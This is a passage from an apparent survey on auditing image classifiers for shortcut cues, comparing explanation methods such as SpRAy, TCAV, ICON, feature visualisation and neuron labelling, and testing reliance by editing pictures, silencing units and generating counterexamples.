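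Influence functions had a similar limitation. When the test picture contained the cue, training pictures with the cue ranked near the top more often for shortcut networks than for other networks. But the auditor had to choose such a test picture and then notice what the top-ranked training pictures had in common.

### Would people reject the faulty classifier?

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to assess dog breed classifiers. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Each participant saw either one of three types of explanation or only the predictions, then rated how likely they would be to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

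| Explanation | Clean, not told | Clean, told | Shortcut, not told | Shortcut, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who knew nothing about shortcuts did not clearly reject the shortcut networks, whichever explanation they saw. Among participants who did know about shortcuts, only the TCAV group rejected these networks.

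The explanations did seem to make uninformed participants more cautious. Those with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the shortcut networks one point below the clean ones, while those without an explanation gave both a 4. But a neutral rating may not stop anyone from using a faulty classifier, and it doesn't show whether the participant had found the cue.

### What the result leaves open

Adebayo and colleagues did not test heatmap clustering, images of units, maps of layers or sparse autoencoders, so their result does not show how well those methods work. Some of these methods do not require the auditor to choose a picture that contains the shortcut. SpRAy, for example, processes every picture of a class, including any that contain the tag. But if the heatmaps do not show a blur, clustering them will probably not reveal it either.

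The researchers briefly examined ACE, which looks for concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments and grouping similar ones. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the pictures and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about shortcuts than people can see. They also criticised the similarity measure. In a simple simulated task, a heatmap of pure noise scored 0.965 against the correct answer, compared with 1 for a perfect heatmap.

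Their alternative replaces the human reader with a second classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the second classifier to distinguish the two types using explanations from 70 networks of each, then tested it on the remaining 30 of each, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The pictures came from two collections of simple shapes, and the cues were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole picture.

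| Explanation | Accuracy, dSprites | Accuracy, 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (integrated gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training pictures | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98 per cent accurate with heatmaps, even for pictures from another class that did not contain the cue. People could see nothing suspicious in these heatmaps.

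However, the classifier had learned from 70 example networks with exactly the shortcut it had to detect. An auditor with one network and an unknown shortcut could not train such a classifier. The experiment shows that the information is there, but the auditor still has no way to extract it.

### Is an explanation better than looking at the answers?

Sixt and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation, automatically discovered concepts and counterfactuals, with a grid of 50 pictures sorted by how confidently the network assigned them to each animal. A counterfactual is a picture that the researchers alter until the network's answer changes. Each of the 240 participants saw the grid, the concepts or the counterfactuals, and then rated each attribute of the animals as relevant or irrelevant to the network.

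The plain grid worked better than the discovered concepts and about as well as the counterfactuals, although counterfactuals helped people judge some attributes more accurately. Few other studies have tested a global method with people looking for a planted shortcut. The concepts correlated only weakly with the network's score (0.34 or less), so better concepts might have helped more. Participants also judged attributes one by one, which is easier than thinking of the right attribute unprompted.

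An explanation can even make people worse at predicting what a classifier will do. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, a 2021 study with 1,150 participants, people predicted the answers of a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves. Their predictions were worse with highlights unrelated to the classifier than with no explanation.

In some user studies, participants get more hints about what to look for. The instructions in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) explain shortcuts using the example of wolves and snow, then ask participants to mark irrelevant concepts. For one of the two models, the researchers had added possible shortcuts to the list of concepts. This tests whether people recognise a shortcut that is listed for them, but not whether they would find it in an ordinary audit.

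### Confirming a cue the network never learned

Even when the auditor can name the cue, correlations in the test pictures can cause a false alarm. Suppose a network recognises melanomas perfectly and was trained only on pictures without a microscope lens. If 90 of 100 melanomas in the auditor's collection show a lens and none of 100 other pictures do, a probe that detects melanomas will correctly predict whether a lens is present in 190 of the 200 pictures. The auditor might conclude that the network uses the lens.

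*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a skin cancer classifier. The method divides the variation in a layer's activations among a list of concepts and the correct answer. If several of these could explain the same variation, the method credits it to the strongest contributor. For the clean network, ICON attributed less than 1 per cent of the total importance in the last two layers to the lens, however strongly the lens and melanoma correlated in the test pictures, while a linear probe's score for the lens rose to 12 per cent. When the researchers planted the lens in up to 90 per cent of the training melanomas, ICON's figure for the lens at the output rose to 43 per cent.

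ICON can detect only concepts on the auditor's list, but it also measures how much variation the list leaves unexplained. A large remainder may mean that the list lacks a shortcut, or that the layer encodes a listed concept in a way that a linear method cannot capture. The auditor cannot tell which from the number alone.

### Cues that are hard to see or name

A heatmap can highlight a tag, but it is less suited to showing properties of the whole picture. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that heatmaps can miss a network's sensitivity to size, position or colour profile. Heatmaps also cannot highlight something that is absent. If a network labels a picture "car" whenever there is no tag, a picture of a car contains nothing for the heatmap to mark.

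SpRAy's results for background brightness in Delzer and Bender's test show that global methods can sometimes detect such cues, but the researchers already knew about that one.

Even experts cannot see some of the cues that networks use. Clinicians, for example, generally cannot point to the features in a brain scan that let a network tell a person's sex. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) therefore compare three networks: the one being audited, one trained for the same task on data balanced by sex, and one trained to predict sex. They rank the regions of the image by their average importance to each network and compare the rankings.

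Suppose the sex network ranks four regions 1, 2, 3, 4, the audited network ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3, and the balanced network ranks them 3, 4, 2, 1. The audited network's rank correlation with the sex network is then 0.8, and the balanced network's is −0.8. This suggests that the biased data led the audited network to rely on regions that reveal sex. The auditor doesn't have to see the cue, but must suspect sex, have labels for it and train two more networks.

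Counterfactuals require less prior knowledge, because the viewer needs to know only what the task is about. If a hair-colour classifier changes its answer when a generator turns a blond woman into a blond man, a person can see that the hair is still blond and that something else changed the answer. Bender and colleagues also used artificial judges with privileged information, such as a second network trained on data without the shortcut, so their results do not show how well people recognise such changes.

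### Discoveries that nobody planted

Researchers have discovered shortcuts in ordinary networks with these methods. In most cases, the method narrowed the search and a person recognised the cue.

| Discovery | What the method provided | What a person contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Blue border, "aeroplane" (SpRAy) | A small cluster of heatmaps with relevance at the edges | Knowing how the software filled empty space |
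| Chinese watermarks, "carton" and other classes (DORA) | A few outlier units | Recognising written characters in the synthetic images |
| Children, "rocking chair" (comparing behaviour with meaning) | Pairs of classes that behave alike | Guessing what the classes share |
| Bird feeder, "hummingbird" (principal components) | Ten components for the class | Seeing that the images showed a feeder |
| Sex, binge drinking from brain scans (ICON) | An importance score for each of 30 named concepts | Putting sex on the list |

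Recognising a bird feeder takes no special training. In similar examples from *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), synthetic images for "nail", "hammer" and "screw" may contain hands and fingers, and viewers need common sense and familiarity with the subject to separate these from the object. Recognising a shortcut in a medical scan may require a specialist, and even a specialist may be unable to tell a person's sex from a brain scan.

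A model can also recognise something without relying on it. *BlueGlass* describes a feature for hands in an object detector, but suggests only that the model might use hands as a shortcut.

The shortcuts a method finds also do not show how many it missed. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) argues that global methods often miss shortcuts that a model uses only occasionally. This is plausible but hard to measure without planting such shortcuts deliberately.

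Newer methods, such as the automatic search by Chen and colleagues, try to rely less on the viewer. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) uses the network's errors. A network that relies on tags will miss boats without tags and mistake tagged cars for boats. Correcting the missed boats tends to strengthen the tag's concept direction, and correcting the false boats tends to weaken it. The two corrections should differ less in their effect on a direction for hulls. The method needs some pictures in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and a person still has to interpret the suspicious direction.

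### How do the methods compare?

The table lists tests with planted shortcuts that include global or concept-based methods. One, *Hide and Seek* (2026), added a coloured block to between 0 and 100 per cent of the training pictures, in steps of ten, and checked whether its concept scores tracked the resulting gap in accuracy.

| Method and study | Planted shortcut | Ground truth | Detection | False alarms |
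|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpRAy, Delzer and Bender | Watermark, brightness and others | Labels for the cue, accuracy by group | From no usable groups to 100% of a group correct | No clean networks |
| Unit heatmaps with example pictures, Achtibat and colleagues | Black border | One network trained to use it, one to ignore it | 89% | 27% |
| TCAV, Adebayo and colleagues | Tag, stripes, blur | Over 85% of answers switch | Tag and stripes, not blur | None found |
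| Extracted concepts, Cardozo and colleagues | Square, stripe, noise | 100 networks with the shortcut, 100 without | 57–74% accuracy | Included in the accuracy |
| Discovered concepts, Sixt and colleagues | Colour, block shape | Changing one attribute at a time | Worse than a grid of pictures | No separate rate |
| ICON, Rane and colleagues | Microscope lens | Accuracy that depends on the lens | Importance rises from about 0 to 43% | Below 1% importance |
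| Concept scores, *Hide and Seek* | Coloured block | Gap in accuracy | Correlation of 0.82 and 0.85 on two datasets | No separate rate |

These numbers can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies used different networks, cues and measures. No study appears to have compared heatmap clustering, unit images, layer maps and sparse autoencoders on the same planted shortcuts. DORA's test with handwritten digits comes close for layer maps, but the digits were ordinary classes rather than shortcuts. Delzer and Bender had little to compare SpRAy with, because they know of no other broadly suitable way to find groups of pictures that share a shortcut, apart from labelling by hand.

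In most of these tests, the researchers or participants also knew which cues to consider. Adebayo and colleagues' uninformed group is the clearest exception, but those participants saw none of the cluster or unit methods.

A fairer comparison could use the 130 object recognition models in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025). They cover 18 types of planted reliance, each with adjustable strength. Some types are deliberately unnatural, such as a suit detector that responds more strongly when a woman wears the suit. A viewer could not easily guess such a cue from common sense, so finding it would be better evidence that the explanation had helped.

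## When do the pictures misrepresent the network?

An explanation method can work as designed and still mislead an auditor about a network. Clusters of heatmaps inherit any faults in the heatmaps, and synthetic images, top photographs, maps and written labels have their own problems. Someone with access to a network can deliberately alter its explanations, but most of these problems appear in networks nobody has tampered with.

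### Do synthetic images take the same path as photographs?

If a synthetic image explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on GoogLeNet with images made by the method of Olah and colleagues. The test used the output units because each stands for a known class.

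In every layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations that two pictures produce. They then rescaled the results:

similarity = (s_synthetic − s_other) / (s_same − s_other)

Here s_synthetic is the correlation between synthetic images and photographs of the same class, s_same is the correlation between photographs of one class, and s_other is the correlation between photographs of different classes. A similarity of 1 means that the network processes the synthetic image like another photograph of its class, and 0 means that the network processes it like a photograph of a different class. If s_synthetic is 0.32, s_same is 0.50 and s_other is 0.30, the similarity is 0.1.

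The similarity was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers. In many of these layers, the activations for a synthetic cat were no more similar to those for a photographed cat than the activations for a photographed pizza were. The similarity rose in the last third, but two pictures can produce similar activations there even if earlier layers processed them differently.

The gap extended to layers that seem to detect parts of objects. It might not matter much if it were limited to the earliest layers, which respond to edges and textures. A synthetic image of a cat may leave out the sofa or grass that usually surrounds one, which would make it less similar to photographs of cats, but probably not as dissimilar as an unrelated picture.

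The test covered only the output units of one network and used one way of making images, so it doesn't show that every synthetic image is wrong. The Chinese characters in DORA's images, for example, did point to a real cue.

### What a maximum leaves out

A synthetic image shows an input that maximises a unit's activation, but it reveals little about the unit's activation on other pictures. For example, suppose two units each have two input pixels, tag and hull, with values between 0 and 1. Unit P computes 0.9 × tag + 0.1 × hull, and unit Q computes 0.1 × tag + 0.9 × hull. Each unit reaches its maximum of 1 when both pixels are 1 and its minimum of 0 when both are 0, so P and Q have the same most activating image and the same least activating image. On a picture with a tag and no hull, however, P has an activation of 0.9 and Q has an activation of 0.1.

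In the earlier toy example, the optimised image showed mostly the tag only because the algorithm stopped after ten steps. If pixel values are capped at 1, running it for long enough brings both the tag and hull pixels to full brightness.

Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. A viewer who knows a unit's highest and lowest activations can guess the midpoint for any new picture and be wrong by at most half the range. For an arbitrary neural network, no way of interpreting the two pictures that produce those extremes can guarantee a better guess, or even guarantee a correct answer about whether the new picture's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

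Knowing that the unit is a convex or monotonic function of the pixels is not enough for the guarantee. The guarantee is possible if the unit is constant or a straight-line function of a single input, but no image classifier is that simple. A viewer can also answer the question about the maximum or minimum if the rate at which the activation changes with the picture has a known, small limit.

A guarantee is demanding because it must hold even for the worst possible network. In experiments by Borowski, Zimmermann and their colleagues, people who saw synthetic images did predict activations better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using these images to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always looking at photographs too.

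Later methods such as MACO and VITAL are designed to keep the images closer to natural data. Görgün and colleagues tested how often a ResNet50 network classified images made for its own output units as the intended class. It did so for 21 per cent of the images made by the method of Olah and colleagues, 29 per cent of MACO's and 99.9 per cent of VITAL's. VITAL's images also produced activations in the last hidden layer that were much more like those produced by photographs.

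Both checks cover the end of the network, but Geirhos and colleagues found the gap mostly in earlier layers. VITAL also optimises its images to produce activations similar to those of photographs, so a high similarity is partly built in. It would be more convincing if people could use the images to predict how a unit responds to new photographs.

### The top pictures are a small sample

Photographs avoid the problem of unnatural input, but the few that activate a unit most can still be unrepresentative. In an invented collection of 10,000 pictures, a unit has a weight of 0.5 for the class "carton":

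| Pictures | Number | Activation | Points added to "carton" per picture | Points in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a watermark | 20 | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| With a cardboard box | 400 | 4 | 2 | 800 |
| With another brown surface | 2,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| Everything else | 7,580 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Watermarks account for only 100 of the 1,900 points, or about 5 per cent, but an auditor would probably call this a watermark unit because the top 10 pictures all have watermarks. Switching off the unit would mostly affect pictures of boxes and brown surfaces. The auditor should still report the watermarks, because 5 points may decide the answer on those 20 pictures.

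Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off each unit of a ResNet50 network in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss (the error measure used in training) changed on each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the average share of a unit's total effect that came from the pictures that activated it most.

| Pictures included | All layers | Last block of layers |
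|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 10 per cent | 31% | 39% |
| Top 50 per cent | 77% | 85% |

A picture in the top 15 mattered about nine times as much as an average picture, but there were too few of them to account for much. One unit responded most strongly to snow and skiing and less strongly to dog-like animals. An auditor who looked only at the top pictures would miss the animals. Similarly, the top picture for "Siberian husky" did not show what that unit usually responds to.

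In *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method for labelling units, the labels fitted the 0.1 per cent of pictures that activated a unit most, but many pictures in the top 1 and 5 per cent showed different things. Colours stayed more consistent than objects, perhaps partly because the collection had few pictures of each object, so good matches soon ran out.

The top-scoring pictures can also fail to show a shortcut. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a network to recognise white shapes on a black background. In about 60 per cent of the training pictures, squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The six pictures with the highest "square" score were all large squares, with no pattern in their position. The researchers also picked six pictures at random from those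 with a score near zero. Three showed other shapes on the left, which suggested that the network treated the left side as weak evidence for a square.

Six pictures are a very small sample, and the researchers knew about the shortcut. But the example makes sense, because a large, clear square scores highly wherever it is, while position matters more when the shape gives a weak signal.

Zimmermann and colleagues found in 2023 that a unit's lower activations are harder to interpret than its highest ones. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that masking a unit's highest activations changed predictions about as much as masking lower ranges. But the labels for some ranges were vague combinations of colours and backgrounds, such as "sky or blue", and were the same for most units. An auditor should sample pictures from several ranges, but shouldn't expect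 each range to have a clear meaning.

### One direction, two meanings

Even a sample from every range shows how a unit behaves on only one dataset. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early language model. A unit can appear to stand for one simple concept in its top sentences from one dataset and for a different concept in those from another. The same happens with directions that combine many units.

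They traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's representations and partly to the narrow range of sentences in any ordinary collection of text. For example, a direction might respond to both years and song titles. Its top sentences will contain years in a collection of history articles, and song titles in a collection of music reviews that never mention years. Each list looks consistent, so an auditor who sees only one of them can't tell that it is incomplete.

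Using a mixed dataset helps. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied units that each promote one particular next word, using a dataset assembled from many smaller ones. The top passages for each unit it examined came from at least two of the smaller datasets. The paper argues that this makes the illusion less likely, but acknowledges that a unit's strongest responses could still all come from one type of text.

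An auditor of an image classifier can collect top pictures from two or more sources and compare them. ImageNet photographs alone could not have revealed the Star Wars unit in CLIP, for example. If the auditor suspects a shortcut, the second source should include pictures of other classes and pictures from other hospitals, cameras or websites, so that the cue and the class do not always occur together.

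### Clusters that exist only on the map

The maps of units and heatmaps in earlier examples came from t-SNE or UMAP, which place points on a plane so that neighbours in the original space stay neighbours. If dᵢⱼ is the original distance between points i and j, t-SNE first computes

p(j | i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

which we can read as the probability that i would choose j as its neighbour. The sum runs over all points except i. The auditor sets roughly how many neighbours each point should have, and the algorithm chooses σᵢ to match. It then moves the points around the plane until similar probabilities computed there agree with the original ones as well as possible.

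Adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves these probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between units in the same group and 2 between units in different groups. The distances are then 1 and 1.41, so the groups are clearly separate. If we add 100 to each squared distance, the distances become 10.05 and 10.10. All the units are almost equally far apart, but the probabilities are the same, so t-SNE can still draw the same clusters.

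*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) found that UMAP has a similar weakness. UMAP drew much the same clusters, though in different positions, for measurements of biological cells and for an artificial dataset with hardly any structure. For 200 nearly equidistant points, tiny changes to the data produced very different maps.

The gap between two clusters on a map doesn't reliably show how far apart they are in the original data. According to the review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), t-SNE and UMAP preserve neighbours regardless of the original distances. UMAP also pulls neighbours together more strongly than t-SNE, which makes its clusters look tighter. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) adds that the maps have discontinuities, where a small change in the data can move a point a long way. Principal component analysis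 doesn't have this problem, but can hide clusters by drawing them on top of each other.

The number of neighbours the auditor chooses per unit can also create or hide a cluster. On DORA's map of ResNet18, the watermark detector and its six sensitive neighbours formed a group of seven. With 30 neighbours per unit, each of the seven must have at least 24 neighbours from outside the group, so the group may merge with others. With only three, evenly spread units may break up into small clumps.

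An auditor who sees a suspicious cluster should check the original distances to see whether its members are closer to one another than to the units around them. They should also redraw the map with several random starting points and numbers of neighbours, because the optimisation can settle on different arrangements. A cluster that appears on only one map may still be worth a quick look, but it is weak evidence of a common strategy.

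### When a unit gets the wrong name

Automatic labels save an auditor from looking at every unit, but a wrong label can hide a shortcut. If the software labels a unit that detects watermarks "cardboard", an auditor checking the class "carton" will have no reason to inspect it.

*CoSy* (2024) tests such labels by generating pictures from them and comparing the unit's activations on these pictures with its activations on ordinary photographs of random things. If the label is good, the generated pictures should activate the unit much more strongly. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, used a similar test on a ResNet50 network and counted how often the generated pictures activated the unit strongly. They did so between 45 and 58 per cent of the time for labels from six earlier methods, and about 86 per cent of the time for labels from the paper's own method.

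In one example, the top pictures for a ResNet18 unit suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Pictures of curly coats activated the unit 98 per cent of the time, but pictures of beards only 26 per cent. The method is designed to discard labels that fail this check, so its high score is not surprising. *LINE* (2026) also generates pictures while searching for labels, much as CoSy does when testing them, which may give it an advantage on CoSy.

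Many of the scores researchers use to judge labels are themselves unreliable. For example, a unit might be equally active on 20 of 1,000 pictures and inactive on the rest. All 20 contain printed text and show a flat surface, and ten of them have a Chinese watermark. Of the other 980 pictures, 180 show a flat surface and none has a Chinese watermark.

| Label | Active pictures that fit the label | Pictures fitting the label that are active | Overlap | AUC |
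|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese watermark | 50% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| Printed text | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Flat surface | 100% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The overlap is the number of pictures that activate the unit and fit the label, divided by the number that do either. It is clearly highest for the correct label. A common test, asking people whether the top pictures fit a label, corresponds to the first column of percentages and does not distinguish "printed text" from "flat surface". The AUC hardly distinguishes "printed text" from "Chinese watermark". A high AUC for Chinese characters therefore shows that a unit encodes them, but the unit may also respond to other things.

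Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 such scores by removing half of a correct label's matches at random, or adding as many wrong ones. A useful score should drop in both cases. Only five clearly did, including the overlap and the ordinary correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the concept. Both of CoSy's scores, the AUC and the difference in mean activation, tended not to drop when the label was too narrow. Tests with generated pictures share this bias because nobody has marked which of the control photographs also fit the label.

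Correlation requires labels for pictures at every level of activation, which are expensive to collect, and it is sensitive to labelling mistakes. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, found that online workers gave the wrong answer about 13 per cent of the time. If a concept appears in 10 of 10,000 pictures, a single worker with that error rate would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 1,300 others. Combining several workers' answers and choosing more informative pictures cut the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720.

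Oikarinen and Weng's comparison on two vision models favoured linear explanations, which describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, over newer labels written by language models. They had developed linear explanations themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful. Linear explanations do suit an auditor, because a description such as "2 × cardboard + 5 × watermark" includes a secondary cue that a single name would omit.

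## How can an auditor test that the model relies on what a picture shows?

An auditor can test for reliance by changing only the suspected cue and checking whether the model's answers change. This test is needed even when an explanation is very clear. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks to classify handwritten digits, colouring a fifth of the training pictures of one digit for each network. They then tested the networks with every picture coloured. The network trained with coloured eights often misclassified other coloured digits as eights, although SpRAy found almost no separation among its heatmaps. The heatmaps for the network trained with coloured ones separated clearly, but colouring the test pictures caused comparatively few errors.

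### Adding or removing the cue

The simplest test is to edit the pictures, as in the earlier experiment that pasted a horse tag onto a picture of a car. Adding a cue is usually easier than removing it. Removing an opaque watermark, for example, requires inventing the pixels it covered.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, put a translucent Chinese watermark in the middle of every ImageNet validation picture. The watermarks in the training pictures gave carton factories' names or contact details, but this one read "shortcut", so a network could not respond to it by recognising a familiar name. The average probability that a ResNet50 gave to "carton" rose from 0.07 to 7.63 per cent, and the network's accuracy on real cartons rose by 40 percentage points. None of the validation cartons originally had a watermark, which may be why the network had recognised only 48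 per cent of them, compared with 76 per cent of all pictures.

The network's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent, but the shortcut probably caused only part of this drop. The probability of "carton" rose by less than 8 points, so many of the new errors must have been other classes. A watermark in the middle of a picture hides part of the object, and any pasted mark can look unnatural to a network that has never seen one there. An auditor therefore needs a control, such as a meaningless mark of the same size.

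The result also depends on which pictures the auditor edits. In three CLIP models, the watermark raised accuracy on the 50 carton pictures by 12 to 16 points (six to eight pictures), but it raised the average probability of "carton" by at most 0.03 points. An auditor who had tested only pictures of other things would have missed the change in accuracy.

### An invented audit

Suppose an auditor suspects that a classifier uses Chinese watermarks to recognise cartons, and has found a group of units that respond to such watermarks on a probe set. The auditor collects 1,000 pictures of things other than cartons and makes two edited copies of each, one with a Chinese watermark and the other with a neutral mark of the same size in the same place.

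| Pictures | Network | Called "carton" | Change from clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Original | 4 | – |
| Neutral mark | Original | 9 | +0.5 points |
| Chinese watermark | Original | 180 | +17.6 points |
| Chinese watermark | Suspected units silenced | 60 | +5.6 points |

The neutral mark adds only 0.5 points, so the watermark's effect can't be due mainly to hiding part of the picture or looking pasted on. The auditor could also test copies of the pictures marked with Latin letters. If the model labelled about 180 of these "carton" too, the cue would be printed text in general rather than Chinese characters.

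Silencing the suspected units removes 120 of the 176 extra "carton" answers, so the units account for about 68 per cent of the effect. This assumes that the silenced network still calls 4 of the clean pictures "carton", which the auditor should check. The other 56 depend on something the auditor hasn't found yet.

### What silencing can get wrong

The count could also fall because silencing has damaged the network. For example, a network that answered "dog" to every picture would never answer "carton". The auditor should therefore measure the silenced network's accuracy on clean pictures, including real cartons, and repeat the test, silencing the same number of randomly chosen units instead. Silencing could make the network worse at recognising other classes, since the watermark unit described earlier also helped a network recognise a puma's whiskers.

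The value that replaces a unit's activation matters too. If a unit has an activation of 5 on clean pictures and 9 on pictures with a watermark, setting it to 5 removes only what the watermark added, while setting it to 0 also removes the activation the unit has on clean pictures.

Silencing a group of units can also mislead the auditor when other units carry the same shortcut. Suppose a watermark adds 6 points to the "carton" score through one group of units, A, and 6 through another, B. If "carton" needs 5 extra points to overtake the correct class, silencing either group leaves the answer at "carton", and the auditor may conclude that neither group matters. If "carton" needs 10 extra points, silencing either group corrects the answer, and each group seems to account for the whole effect. The 68 per cent in the audit is therefore not the share of the shortcut that those units carry. Reporting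 scores as well as answers helps, because silencing either group removes 6 of the 12 added points in both cases.

If developers train the network further after silencing the units, the remaining units could learn to detect the watermark, because it still predicts the label in the training data.

### Class Artifact Compensation

Anders and colleagues developed a method called Class Artifact Compensation that both tests and repairs a model. It works on a concept direction v, scaled to length 1, instead of single units. The auditor finds v in much the same way as for TCAV, from pictures of one class with and without the cue. The method then replaces the activations x of a picture with

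x′ = x − (v · x) v + (v · z) v

This moves the picture along v until it is level with a reference point z, and changes nothing at right angles to v.

In the projecting form, z is the average of the pictures without the cue. The replacement becomes a permanent step in the network, which needs no further training. In the augmenting form, z is the average of the pictures with the cue. The method adds the cue to a random share of the training pictures from all classes and continues training, so that the cue no longer predicts the class. Developers can also paste a simple cue directly into the pictures.

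Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), and v · z is 2 for pictures without a watermark and 7 for pictures with one. A picture with a watermark has the activations (5, 5), so v · x is 7. The projecting form subtracts 5v and leaves (2, 1). The augmenting form would add 5v to a clean picture with activations (2, 1), giving (5, 5).

The projecting form changes every picture, including those without the cue, and Delzer and Bender point out that this can remove useful information. For example, if a carton without a watermark has activations (4, 2) because of its cardboard, v · x is 4, and projection reduces the activations to (2.8, 0.4). A cue that is a shortcut for one class may be good evidence for another, but projection removes it for both.

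Anders and colleagues tested the augmenting form on the digit networks. Some of the networks had been only about 10 per cent accurate when every digit was coloured. After the repair, they were nearly as accurate on coloured digits as on the ordinary test set, where they scored about 99 per cent.

A test on 100 ImageNet classes compared repaired networks with networks that had received the same extra training on unedited pictures. The repaired networks were much more accurate on pictures with the Chinese carton watermark or the pattern of cut pieces from the class "jigsaw puzzle". But some other cues that stood out in the SpRAy clusters, such as a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, hardly affected either kind of network. These clusters were real, but the networks don't seem to have relied much on the cues.

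The projecting form is harder to judge. In one dataset of skin lesions, coloured plasters appear only next to harmless moles. When the researchers added the plaster direction to the activations in one layer, the average probability of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.30, and projection brought it back to 0.96. However, projection removed the same direction they had added, so much of the recovery followed from the test's design. The digits gave better evidence because the researchers added colour to the pictures rather than a direction to the activations. Projection improved accuracy on the coloured digits, while projecting out a random direction made it much worse.

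Projection can also overcorrect. A network that classified faces as male or female used shirt collars as evidence for "male". Adding the collar direction raised the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.94, but projection then lowered it to 0.40. Heatmaps suggested that the direction also included uncovered ears. For men, projection corrected 8.4 per cent of the wrong answers and made 0.4 per cent of the right ones wrong. For women, it corrected 3.1 per cent of the wrong answers and made 0.9 per cent of the right ones wrong. Since 94 per cent of the original answers were right, the network lost more correct answers than it gained.

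### Comparing groups of real pictures

An auditor can avoid artificial edits by comparing real pictures in which the cue and the label agree with real pictures in which they disagree. One cue and two classes make four groups, and the average group accuracy gives each group the same weight. A classifier that follows only the cue scores 100 per cent in two groups and 0 in the other two, so its average is 50 per cent even if the cue and the label rarely disagree.

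Groups of real pictures may differ in more than the cue. For example, cartons without a watermark may come from other websites and have different lighting. The groups in which the cue is misleading are also often tiny. If a network classifies 7 of 10 such pictures correctly, its true accuracy on that kind of picture could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 per cent.

### Generating counterexamples

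The tests described so far require the auditor to name the cue. Counterfactuals remove this requirement, and Bender and colleagues use them to test and repair models in a method called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation.

A network trained to detect smiles, for example, may have learned that smiling faces usually have a bold watermark. A diffusion model guided by the network alters a picture of a serious face until the network's answer changes to "smiling". A teacher, who may be a person, then compares the two pictures. The teacher labels the new picture "smiling" if the mouth has changed, but keeps the label "not smiling" if only the watermark has become bolder. The network then trains on these new pictures along with its original data, and the process repeats.

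The share of generated pictures that the teacher accepts as real changes of class measures how well the network has learned the task. If the teacher accepts only 30 of 200, most of the edits that flipped the network's answer did not change the mouth.

The researchers compared the method with other repairs on the five tasks that Delzer and Bender later used to test SpRAy. The table gives average group accuracy. "Balanced last layer" means retraining only the final layer on equally sized groups. "Gradient penalty" is a later version of Class Artifact Compensation that trains the network to be less sensitive to the cue's direction.

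| Method | Squares | Smiling | Blond | Tissue | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 51.1% | 51.3% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 65.9% |
| Balanced last layer | 52.1% | 53.0% | 77.5% | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| Projecting compensation | 78.6% | 65.9% | 74.4% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| Gradient penalty | 78.6% | 68.7% | 74.5% | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| Generated counterexamples | 94.5% | 79.6% | 79.1% | 78.7% | 83.9% |

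The new method does not need labels for the cue, whereas the other repairs received perfect ones. It also worked when the training data contained no exceptions to the shortcut. But in most of the experiments the teacher was a second, unbiased network, and anyone who had such a network could use it instead. Human teachers also improved the network, although the researchers tried this only on the squares. When the teacher answered at random, the network's accuracy fell to chance.

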